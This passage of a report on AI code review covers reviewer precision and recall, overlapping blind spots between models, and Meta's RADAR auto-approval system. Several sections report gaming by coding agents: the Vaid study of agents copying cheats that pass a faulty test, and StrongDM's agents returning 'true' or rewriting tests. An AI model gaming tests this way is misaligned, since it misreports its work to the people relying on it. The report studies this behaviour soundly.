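value of a finding = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here C_saved is what the team saves by catching a real defect, C_verification is the effort of checking the finding, and C_false alarm is any further harm from a false alarm, such as a needless edit. Say a real finding saves 60 minutes, checking takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5. At 50 percent precision, each finding saves the team an average of 30 − 10 − 2.5 = 17.5 minutes. At 20 percent, the team loses an average of 2 minutes per finding.

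OpenAI gave up some recall for higher precision because developers stop using slow or noisy tools. When it trains models to write code, it prefers oversensitive checks, since no developer has to read those false alarms. The monitoring company Datadog, which handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, limits its AI reviewer to reliability risks and excludes style, according to AAIF, a Linux Foundation project on AI agents. A reviewer's recall therefore depends partly on what its makers chose to exclude.

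### Tests with known defects

In June 2024, OpenAI described CriticGPT, an early AI reviewer trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that people preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones in 63 percent of cases, but it sometimes invented bugs. Eighteen months later, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that it was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use.

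More recent tests use defects from real projects. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with 174 bugs that developers had fixed in 11 open-source Python projects. They traced each bug to the pull request that had apparently introduced it and asked AI systems to review that pull request. Other AI models then judged whether any review comment identified the bug.

*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced a similar test, which GitHub built from pull requests on its own site. GitHub also makes the product that came first. That product's scores come from a short blog note by Foma (2026), an AI agent that retrieved them from the benchmark's public ranking on 11 October.

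*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) used short programming exercises instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs and could see some of the tests. Dong kept 110 programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set, and 150 that passed both, then asked other models which ones to block.

| Test | Reviewer | Recall | Precision or false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues, November 2026 | GPT-5.2, revising its own review | 33% | At least 78% of comments useful |
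| Pereira and colleagues, November 2026 | Gemini Code Assist | 8% | 78% of comments useful |
| ReviewBench, October 2026 | GitHub's Copilot Code Review | 26% | 88% precision |
| Dong, November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30% | Blocked 16% of correct programs |
| Dong, November 2026 | Three model families, 20 readings | 48% | Blocked 36% of correct programs |

None of these studies gave people and current AI systems the same code under the same conditions, so the figures can't show which is better at finding defects. The recall of a third in Pereira and colleagues' test is lower than the 35 to 61 percent of ordinary planted defects that people found in experiments, but the defects in that test had all escaped whatever review the projects carried out before merging. An AI that catches a third of the bugs people let through could be very valuable, even if it missed many that people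 would have caught. Dong's defects had likewise already got past a set of tests.

Pereira and colleagues' figure could also be too high or too low. They used an AI model to discard bugs that a reviewer couldn't have recognised from the code, which probably raised recall. The bugs and their fixes have been public for years, so models may have seen them in training. On the other hand, GPT-5.2 was about a year old when the paper appeared. It did better on serious bugs, finding 46 percent of the high-severity ones and 27 percent of the medium-severity ones.

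More than three quarters of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, yet it found only one in twelve of the known bugs. A reviewer can therefore make sensible comments and still miss most defects. Another benchmark, *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), followed reviews over several rounds of discussion and revision, and the existing AI review systems it tested also had consistently low recall.

The false alarms in Dong's test matter more than they seem to, because most programs are correct. If 10 of every 100 programs were defective, GPT-5.6 Terra with eight readings would block 3 of those 10 and about 14 of the 90 correct ones, so only about one in six blocked programs would have a defect.

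Some defects were also hard for any reviewer to find. The first three model families missed 57 of the 110 defective programs in every reading. For 44 of these, two AI raters agreed that the task description left the right answer unclear. Nobody could have found those defects from the code and the task description alone, though a human reviewer who knew what the customer wanted might have noticed them.

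### What companies report from their own code

Once a tool is in daily use, nobody knows how many defects it misses. Companies mostly report how developers respond to its comments. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* lists two such measures: thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and whether developers resolve flagged issues before merging.

Early tools did badly by this standard. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) studied AI tools in GitHub projects and found that 60 percent of valid comments by people led to a change in the code, compared with 0.9 to 19.2 percent of valid comments by AI, depending on the tool. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its engineers changed their code after 52.7 percent of the AI's comments. The tools had improved, but OpenAI was also measuring its own product among its own staff.

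*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites an even higher figure from the appliance maker Beko, where developers resolved 73.8 percent of automated comments. It also warns that closing a comment thread, applying a suggested edit and repairing the defect are different things. Acceptance can vary within one company. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a security reviewer that was tried for a week in one production line, where 84 percent of its comments on C and C++ code were accepted, but the rate remained low in another line.

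Anthropic runs its AI reviewer on nearly every pull request its engineers open. The company's announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026), says the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. The reviewer found issues in 84 percent of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31 percent of those with fewer than 50 changed lines. It once warned that a one-line change would stop users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

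Anthropic adds that engineers marked less than 1 percent of findings as incorrect. Precision could still be below 99 percent, because an engineer who thinks a comment is wrong may ignore it without marking it. The increase in comments is good evidence that more code now gets some criticism, but it doesn't show how many defects the AI misses.

Escaped defects would be a better measure. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged changes at OpenAI later needed bug fixes, but they give no numbers. Most companies couldn't provide any. Kerner reports that in a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a website for engineering leaders, only 22 percent of respondents said their organisation tracked escaped defects.

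### When two checks miss the same defects

An AI reviewer with good recall may add little if it misses the same defects as the check before it. Suppose a program has 100 defects, and reviewers A and B would each find 60 of them working alone. If B finds the defects that A missed as easily as any others, B catches 60 percent of the remaining 40, and 16 escape. If B catches only a fifth of those 40, 32 escape.

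In the bad case, B still finds 60 defects, but A had already found 52 of them. A company that tested the reviewers separately would measure 60 percent for each and have no reason to expect trouble. To detect the overlap, it has to give both reviewers the same code and compare the defects they find.

The concern is greatest when the same AI system writes and reviews the code. In the LeadDev survey, 47 percent of respondents said their organisation relies on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, the review vendor that sponsored the survey, benefits if companies decide they need a separate reviewer. In the same survey, 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, so relying on agents doesn't mean people have stopped reading it. And 74 percent said a person usually or always verifies what an AI reviewer flags, which catches false alarms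 but not the defects the AI missed.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much different reviewers overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted 150 errors in them. In a fresh session that included only the finished work, Claude found 56 of the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given the same material, found 64:

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it |
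|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 |

GPT-5.4 found 63 percent of the errors that Claude had found, but only 31 percent of those that Claude had missed. The two models, though made by different companies, therefore missed many of the same errors. A second review by Claude helped much less than GPT-5.4's review, finding at most 8 of the 94 errors that the first had missed.

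The gain from using another company's model may have come from that model's ability instead of its independence. Where a comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, while Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Software matched the findings to the planted errors by line number and keyword, which may have put Claude at a disadvantage because it wrote many of its reviews in English while the answer key was in Korean. Claude had also planted the errors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model overlooks mistakes it made by accident.

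### Whether a model overlooks its own mistakes

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested accidental mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions without running them, and returned either the original or a corrected version. The table shows how many of the final programs passed hidden tests:

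| Author of the program | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 wrote 33 programs that failed. When each model reviewed them, GPT-5.5 repaired 21 and Claude repaired 26. So a model can recognise many of its own mistakes, and the other model's advantage was modest. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it repaired three programs and broke 13 that had worked. Using a reviewer from another company did harm here because that reviewer was worse at the task. The reviewers could also solve each problem from scratch, which is possible with a contest problem but rarely with a change to a large program.

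AI reviewers do much worse on mistakes in larger projects. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models requests in series of 20, based on the histories of 140 real Python projects. For each model, they paired 109 wrong solutions with correct solutions by the same model to the same requests. All ten models then judged all 2,180 solutions, including their own, without knowing which model had written each one.

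The models, which were recent systems including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were right 53 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77 and 95 percent of the wrong solutions. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they rejected between 41 and 58 percent of the correct ones.

Agents in this experiment usually submitted their work once their own tests passed, so the remaining mistakes were probably the least obvious ones. That may explain why self-review worked so much better on contest problems. It also makes the experiment reasonably close to how companies use AI review, since coding agents normally test their work before anyone reviews it. But accepting or rejecting a whole solution is a different task from listing possible defects for a person to check.

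OpenAI's coding agent Codex and its AI reviewer use the same underlying model, so OpenAI has some evidence from practice on how well a model reviews its own code. Authors changed the code after 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53 percent on human-written ones. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues consider it similarly effective on both, but the differences could mean that the reviewer has the same blind spots as Codex, or that the bugs in Codex's code are harder to find. The known bugs came from comments by an earlier AI reviewer, so the test leaves out any that the earlier reviewer missed.

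A model might also detect a fault in its own code but judge it too leniently. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to one by the Chinese model DeepSeek 75 percent of the time, while two other models comparing the same solutions preferred Claude's about 64 percent of the time. Style seems to explain most of this preference. When only one solution had written documentation, Claude chose the documented one 84 percent of the time. After the researchers removed such differences in style, Claude showed no significant preference for its own code.

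Dong's results also show how easily a difference in strictness can look like a difference in the ability to notice defects. Over eight readings, a stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the programs blocked only about 4 percent of the defective ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 30 percent. But when advisory criticisms are counted too, the same-company model flagged 59 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra 35 percent. The same-company model also criticised more of the correct programs, 34 percent compared with 19 percent.

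### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Agents can also lose their independence by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which one of the tests for a programming problem was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions to report a task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to pass the tests. An agent cheated if, for example, its program returned the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

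Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check marked a program as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating program marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it then cheated. Vaid suggests that the record showed agents how to cheat and also made cheating seem allowed, because the cheat was the only code that passed. Hiding rejected code from other agents might help, though Vaid hasn't tested this.

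Warnings from honest agents worked best before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82 percent when the cheat was labeled as accepted. Similarly, a bad shortcut that gets past a company's reviewers may become an example for every agent that later reads the code.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Susceptibility varied a great deal between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. Tests that can't be passed without cheating are also presumably less common in real projects than in these experiments, so the percentages don't predict how often agents cheat in practice.

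### Repeating the review and varying the checks

People share blind spots too. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, 79 percent of reviewers initially missed the unchecked number, so a second person would probably have missed it too. Heartbleed's author and reviewer overlooked the same missing check. At Lucent, four reviewers found no more defects than two. Human reviewers aren't fully independent, so it would be unfair to demand that AI reviewers be.

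By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. If it can't detect some kind of defect, that defect may escape review at thousands of companies at once. Human reviewers at different companies are less likely to all miss the same kind.

The advantage of AI is that a company can run it again whenever it likes. In Dong's test, GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7 percent of defective programs in one reading and 30 percent in eight. If its misses had been independent from one reading to the next, eight readings would have caught

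1 − (1 − 0.107)⁸ ≈ 60%

so the seven extra readings added about 19 percentage points, where independent ones would have added about 49. Each extra reading also brings more false alarms. At Anthropic's prices, eight separate reviews of one change would cost between 120 and 200 dollars.

Changing an AI reviewer's instructions can help more than running the same ones again. When Dong added a sentence telling the AI to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, it flagged 25 of 56 defective programs in a single reading, up from 10. False alarms also seemed to rise, though that could be due to chance. Human reviewers respond to such instructions too, as Braz and colleagues found when they asked reviewers to look for security problems.

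Different models may also find different flaws. The security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three popular open-source libraries for flaws. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports 121 distinct findings, 100 of which came from only one model. Each model ran only once per library, so a second run by the same model might also have produced many new findings. So little overlap suggests, by the logic of capture-recapture, that many more flaws remain. The findings still needed checking, since 13 of the 55 rated high or critical didn't work when Echo tried to exploit them.

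The best evidence of nearly independent checks comes from combining AI with ordinary software. Dong planted faults in scientific data and checked it with a program based on the data's documentation and with an AI model. The program flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, the AI flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. Fully independent checks with those detection rates would have flagged about 114. In another test, a program that compared the numbers in reports with their sources caught all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the 25 that were consistently false. The AI flagged 23 of those 25.

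Dong's tests were on data and reports, but code can also be checked without relying on a model's opinion, for example with tests written by someone other than the author. Cuadron and Gupta ran hidden tests after every request and, when a test failed, told the agent only that verification had failed. Given one repair attempt after each such message, agents completed 59 percent of the 20-request series, up from 51 percent. The repairs sometimes broke other parts of the program, so they needed checking too.

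## 2026: Meta's system for approving low-risk changes without a person

At Meta, a code change can be merged without anyone reading it if it passes a series of automatic checks. The system, called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), picks out changes that are unlikely to do harm and leaves the rest for people to review. Adams and colleagues describe it in the same May 2026 paper that reported the growth in the company's code. RADAR is the best-documented case of a large company merging code with no human review.

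### How Meta scores the risk of a change

RADAR relies on a risk score that Meta first developed for code freezes, periods when a company stops most changes to its software. Meta froze code around holidays, when many people use its products and few engineers are at work to repair them. At one stage, Meta held back any change to folders that experts had listed as dangerous. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, checked the lists against past incidents. The lists would have stopped 27 percent of all changes and caught 38 percent of those that caused an incident, which is not much better than stopping changes at random.

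A statistical model that stopped the same number of changes would have caught 61 percent. The best warning sign was a change to a file involved in an earlier incident. But the model couldn't read code, so it might flag a harmless edit to a comment because of the file's history.

Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained language models to read the changes themselves. A model received a change's title, test plan and code, and learned to answer 1 if the change had caused an incident and 0 if it hadn't. For a new change, the probability that the model gives to the answer 1 is the risk score. The test data came from three months in 2023 and included 305 incidents and 181,052 ordinary changes:

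| Share of changes flagged as riskiest | Incidents caught by the statistical model | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Adams and colleagues illustrate the current score with a better figure, in which flagging 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. Suppose 200 of 100,000 changes cause an incident. The 10,000 flagged changes would include 120 of them, or 12 per thousand, and the 90,000 unflagged changes would include 80, or 0.9 per thousand. An unflagged change is much safer than a flagged one, but 40 percent of incidents still come from unflagged changes.

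Engineers also want to know why a change looks risky. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) highlighted the two blocks of code in each change that got the most attention from the model. The highlights made up 26 percent of the changed lines on average, and 54 percent of the time they covered the lines that experts blamed for an outage. They would help a reviewer decide where to start, but the reviewer would still need to read the rest of the change.

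By August 2025, Meta had 19 uses for its risk tools (Meta, 2025). Most of them warn people or hold back risky changes. RADAR instead uses the risk score to decide which changes nobody needs to read.

### The stages

RADAR first sorts changes by author and source. It separates changes made by people from those made by bots, and divides the bot changes into three kinds. The first comes from deterministic codemods, programs that make the same mechanical edit in many places, such as replacing an old function name with a new one. The second comes from AI codemods, which use a language model to write each edit. The third comes from RACER, Meta's coding agent for routine maintenance, which follows a runbook, or prepared set of instructions, for each type of job.

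People vet a deterministic codemod once, and after that its changes need neither a risk score nor an AI review. The other sources face stricter conditions:

| Source of the change | Risk score must be among the lowest | AI reviews each change | 60-day record and daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | No score needed | No | No |
| AI codemod | 20% | Yes | No |
| RACER runbook | 20%, or 50% if on an approved list | Yes | Yes |
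| Person | 5% | Yes | No |

Meta writes these thresholds as P5, P20 and P50. Each organisation within the company can change these defaults. One has loosened the threshold for bots so far that the score hardly matters, and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

People face the strictest threshold because a person's next change could be about anything. A runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, so Meta can judge it by its record. The "person" category includes people who submit code that an AI wrote for them.

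To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. It also needs few reverts, few rejections by people, and a minimum number of merged changes, which Adams and colleagues don't specify. That minimum matters because incidents are rare. A runbook that has made n changes without an incident could still have a true incident rate as high as about 3/n. Liu and colleagues put the rate for changes at Meta at about two per thousand, and it would take 1,500 clean changes to show that a runbook's rate is below that. A clean record over a few hundred changes is therefore weak evidence of safety.

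Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 merged changes. The cap's stated purpose is to stop one runbook from flooding the queue, but it also limits the damage a faulty runbook can do before somebody notices.

RADAR next excludes changes to open-source code, changes to code covered by US rules on financial reporting, and anything that requires extra reviews. It also blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that work in sensitive areas. For changes by people, it checks that the author belongs to a group that responds when the software fails and has either a suitable job or enough recent experience. It also excludes unfinished work and anything a reviewer has already rejected.

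A change that also meets the risk threshold goes to the AI reviewer, which reads the code and sorts each edit into safe or risky categories. Deleting unused code, adding tests and correcting documentation count as safe. Bugs, security holes, slow code and large structural changes are risk signals, and a single one sends the change to a person. The AI must also rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the AI is right when it is that confident. AI reviewers have missed more than half of the known defects in recent tests, so RADAR's safety probably comes more from the choice of changes than from the AI's reading of them.

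Builds, tests and other automated checks must succeed before the merge. A bot's change then waits for a period, which Meta can adjust, so that a person can still object. A human author whose change has passed can merge it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change meets further criteria, RADAR waives that later review too.

### One clean-up change

Suppose an online shop has removed a banner that told customers how much more they had to spend for free delivery, but the function that calculated the amount is still in the code. A RACER runbook for deleting unused code finds the function, removes its 24 lines, runs the tests and submits the change.

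RADAR identifies the runbook and finds that it has a clean 60-day record and is below its daily cap. The file is not on any exclusion list. The deletion's risk score is higher than that of 31 percent of changes, which is within the P50 threshold for runbooks on the approved list. The deletion would have failed at P20, and also at P5, the threshold that would have applied if a person had submitted it.

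The AI reviewer searches for other uses of the function and finds none. It classifies the change as the removal of unused code, with a confidence of 9. The tests pass, nobody objects during the delay, and RADAR merges the change.

Suppose the shop's weekly email also uses the function, but looks it up by a name stored in a database, so a search of the code would not find that use. If no test covers the email either, the change passes every stage and the next email fails to go out. A colleague who had worked on the email might have remembered the connection, but one who hadn't worked on it would probably have approved the change too.

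### What Meta reports

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. On its busiest day it reviewed about 25,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

The paper gives these rates only as fractions of the rates for other changes. If one in 500 other changes causes an incident, RADAR's rate is one in 25,000, or about 20 incidents in total. The rates also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including the 38 percent it did not merge. If none of those reached users, counting only merged changes would raise the fractions to about 1/2 for reverts and 1/31 for incidents. If people later merged many of them, the published rates partly reflect human review.

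Meta also relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues say this raised the share of changes approved and did not make the software less safe. They report a 60 percent approval rate after the switch but give no earlier rate, and their safety figures combine all 535,290 changes. A better test would look only at changes with scores between P25 and P50, which needed a person before the switch and could go through automatically after it. If engineers reverted these no more often after the switch, that would be evidence that the extra automation did no harm.

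The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed changes. A time can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the figure needs interpreting. Houck takes it to mean that changes closed 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70 percent. If it means that human-reviewed changes took 330 percent longer, the reduction is 77 percent. The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35 percent. Part of each difference may come from comparing simple changes with harder ones.

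### Why the low failure rates don't show that automatic review is as good

RADAR selects the changes that are least likely to fail, so they would fail less often than other changes no matter who reviewed them. Data from 2023, when human review was the normal practice at Meta, give an idea of how large this effect is. The half of changes with the lower risk scores caused 11.5 percent of the incidents, about an eighth as many as the other half.

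Lowering RADAR's rate from an eighth to a fiftieth takes a further reduction by a factor of about six. The AI reviewer may have caught faults that people would have missed. But the stricter thresholds, the excluded files and the simplicity of clean-up work would also lower the rate, and Adams and colleagues can't separate these causes. They acknowledge that changes were not assigned to RADAR at random.

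RADAR's incident rate fell much further than its revert rate, which also suggests that its advantage comes mainly from choosing changes with low risk scores. Meta trained the score to predict incidents, not reverts, so choosing changes this way should reduce incidents much more. The gap may have other causes, since engineers sometimes revert a change as a precaution.

Mockus and colleagues found the same problem in reverse, in data where changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents. They did not conclude that reviewers cause incidents. Engineers often sense which changes are dangerous and ask more people to review them, and some of those changes fail anyway. Likewise, a low incident rate among changes that nobody reviewed isn't evidence for dropping human review.

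Adams and colleagues offer one piece of evidence about what human reviewers would have done. Experts examined all the production incidents, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This may mean the experts judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of the faults. It could also mean that no human reviewer did catch them, which would be no surprise if nobody had read the changes before the merge.

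The first meaning is probably the intended one, and it would make the check the most relevant evidence in the paper. It would also be a surprising result, because if there were about 20 incidents, even reviewers who caught only one fault in five would be expected to catch four. The AI reviewer might have removed all the easy faults, leaving only those that nobody could see in the code. Or the experts may have decided too quickly that a fault was invisible. Adams and colleagues don't describe how the experts reached their judgement or whether they knew that RADAR had approved the changes.

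The figures more strongly support the argument that RADAR saves reviewers' time. At ten minutes each, reading the 331,720 merged changes would have taken about 55,000 hours. If those changes caused at most 20 incidents, even a perfect reviewer would have spent more than 2,700 hours for each one prevented. Meta's reviewers could almost certainly use that time better on riskier code. So RADAR may be worth using even if it reviews less well than people do.

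This calculation leaves out smaller defects and what people learn by reading each other's changes. Adams and colleagues mention an analysis suggesting that little knowledge has been lost so far, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they don't present its results. People would miss little by not reading the deletion of an unused function, but they would miss more if Meta extended RADAR to changes that alter how a product works.

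### Similar systems elsewhere

PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for building AI models, now has its own version of RADAR, called GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). PyTorch (2026) explained when announcing the plan that RADAR is "predicated on trust of the author". GreenLight approves changes only from the project's maintainers, who could already approve changes to the same files, so a stranger can't use it to get code merged. Since September 2026, GitHub's AI reviewer has also been able to give approvals that count towards a project's requirements, though this option is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

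At the web-hosting company Vercel, an agent reviews and merges 58 percent of the pull requests in one large codebase. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9, according to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*.

Comparisons at other companies have the same weakness as Meta's. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* cites figures from the customer-service software company Intercom, where AI approves more than 19 percent of pull requests with no human reviewer. Engineers there reverted 0.53 percent of AI-written changes and 5.39 percent of human-written ones. If Intercom's developers give agents the easier tasks, the tenfold difference may be due more to the tasks than to the quality of the code or its review.

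### A trial that could settle the question

Meta could compare the two kinds of review fairly by randomly dividing the changes that RADAR approves into two halves. One half would merge as they do now, and the other would wait for a human reviewer who didn't know that RADAR had approved them. Because the split would be random, any clear difference in failures would be due to the human review. The count would have to include changes that the reviewer rejected, since one purpose of review is to prevent bad merges.

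Meta has already run this kind of experiment on risky changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a trial on 15,794 changes with risk scores in the top 5 percent. For a randomly chosen half, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned the author if they tried to merge without an expert's approval. Reviewers wrote 6 percent more comments on those changes, and authors abandoned 13 percent more changes. The time from submission to merge rose by less than half a percent, which shows that Meta can assign review at random without slowing its engineers much. The researchers measured signs of careful review instead of incidents, so the trial doesn't show whether the extra reviewer prevented any failures.

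A trial of RADAR would need far more changes, because incidents among low-risk changes are so rare. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between two small failure rates p₁ and p₂, by the usual standard of statistical significance, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

changes. Suppose one automatically approved change in 25,000 causes an incident, and human review would halve that. Each group then needs about 1.2 million changes. Even if RADAR approved 15,000 a day, 60 percent of its busiest day's total, the trial would take more than five months, and people would have to review half of those changes.

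Reverts are more common, so Meta could get an answer from them sooner. If engineers revert 1 percent of automatically approved changes and human review would cut that to 0.8 percent, about 35,000 changes in each group would be enough to detect the difference. RADAR could approve that many in five days, though Meta would have to wait some weeks for the reverts. The human reviews would take about 5,900 hours at ten minutes each. Engineers who don't know which group a change belongs to could also judge whether each revert fixed a real defect or was just a precaution.

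For changes written by people, Meta would have to randomise whole teams instead of single changes. Authors may take more care with all their code when they know a colleague might read it, so a trial that split each author's changes between the two groups would miss any harm from losing that care. Some teams would work for several months knowing that nobody would read their low-risk changes, while others kept their reviewers.

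## 2026: The dispute over whether people must still review code

Meta's system approves only changes that look unlikely to do harm, and people still review the rest. Some researchers and companies want to go much further and stop requiring human review for most code. Others say a person must approve every change. The two sides disagree about facts such as how many defects people find that agents miss, which more data could settle. They also disagree about who should be responsible when software fails, and data can't resolve that.

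*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the fullest case for ending mandatory review. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues from existing studies and presents no new data.

### Whether agents can do everything reviewers do

Monperrus claims that agents can serve every purpose of review at least as well as people, and more cheaply. He argues that when looking for defects, people notice surface problems but often miss deep errors in logic, while an agent can read the whole file, the tests and the history of every changed function, and can run the code. He cites SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The share of these that the best agents could resolve rose from under 2 percent to more than 70 percent in about two years.

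Fixing a fault that a user has described is a different task from finding one that nobody has noticed. In recent tests, AI reviewers missed more than half of the known defects, and nobody has compared them directly with people on the same code. Monperrus's claim about defects may be true, but he hasn't shown it. He puts a direct comparison first on his list of future research and concedes that, until someone makes one, claims about whether AI or human reviewers are better "rest on proxy evidence".

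Monperrus's argument is stronger on style, since software was correcting formatting long before language models existed. Replacing review as a way to share knowledge is harder. He says an agent can explain any file on request and update the documentation at every merge, which he thinks is more reliable than a busy colleague's remarks. But a programmer has to know what to ask. Someone who doesn't know that an online shop's checkout page has its own copy of the delivery rule won't ask about it. Monperrus accepts that teams may lose informal conversations, and suggests replacing them with pair programming, design discussions and mentoring. All of these take people's time, which would use up some of the savings.

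### Whether people can check what agents write

Most companies first responded to coding agents by having the agent write code and a person review it. Monperrus calls this a dead end because people can't keep up and because their approval gives no real assurance. The first reason is well supported, since reviews slowed at hundreds of companies after they adopted agents.

The second reason is weaker. Monperrus writes that reviews of agents' code turn into rubber stamps, but he cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which predates coding agents. The newer habituation study, in which reviewers approved more of agents' changes over time, would have supported his claim better. Chen and Stratton's data are evidence against it, because reviewers sent back a larger share of changes after companies adopted agents. Monperrus also argues that agents' mistakes are hard to spot because the code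 looks plausible. AI reviewers have the same difficulty. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, they judged agents' finished work correctly only 53 percent of the time.

Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change. A person would see only a summary of what the agents had agreed, and would step in if they reported uncertainty or the change crossed a risk threshold. But a defect that all the agents miss causes no uncertainty, so it would never reach the person. He recommends using several models with different instructions and training them to report uncertainty. This should help, but in Song's experiment a model from a second company found only 31 percent of the errors that the first model had missed.

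Under Monperrus's proposal, people would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. His proposal is therefore less extreme than his title, though he thinks agents' approval is enough for most features, bug fixes and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

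### Whether reading still pays

Finally, Monperrus claims that human review of routine changes is no longer worthwhile. He says developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their time on review, but the Google study he cites measured 8 percent. Reviewers at Microsoft, however, now typically spend 6 to 10 hours a week on it. Monperrus also describes agents' reviews as instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's take 20 minutes on average, and repeated reviews of the same code by one model often give different verdicts.

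The economic argument itself is sound, but its conclusion depends on the change. Reading a change is worthwhile as a check on errors if

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that it contains a defect every other check has missed, r is the chance that the reader finds it, L is the cost if it escapes, and c is the cost of reading. Suppose a clean-up change has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a defect that would cost 10,000 dollars, and a reader would find it half the time. Reading the change saves 50 cents on average, which doesn't pay for ten minutes of an engineer's time. If a change to the payment system has a one in 100 chance of a 50,000-dollar defect, reading it saves 250 dollars on average and is worth an hour.

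These numbers are invented, and few companies know their own figures. Monperrus expects p to fall as agents improve, which is reasonable for each change. But he has no measurements showing that most changes are no longer worth reading.

### StrongDM: tests that the agents can't see

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to companies' systems, has gone further than Monperrus proposes. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) published its AI team's rules, which include "Code must not be reviewed by humans" and also forbid people to write code. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025.

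The team soon found ordinary tests inadequate, because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", or could rewrite the test to match its code. The team began using what it calls scenarios, each describing something a user wants to do from start to finish. It often kept them outside the codebase, so that agents couldn't see them and tailor code to them. For the shop, a scenario might follow a customer with a 50-dollar basket through to payment and check that delivery stays free throughout. An agent that had changed the basket page but not the checkout page would fail.

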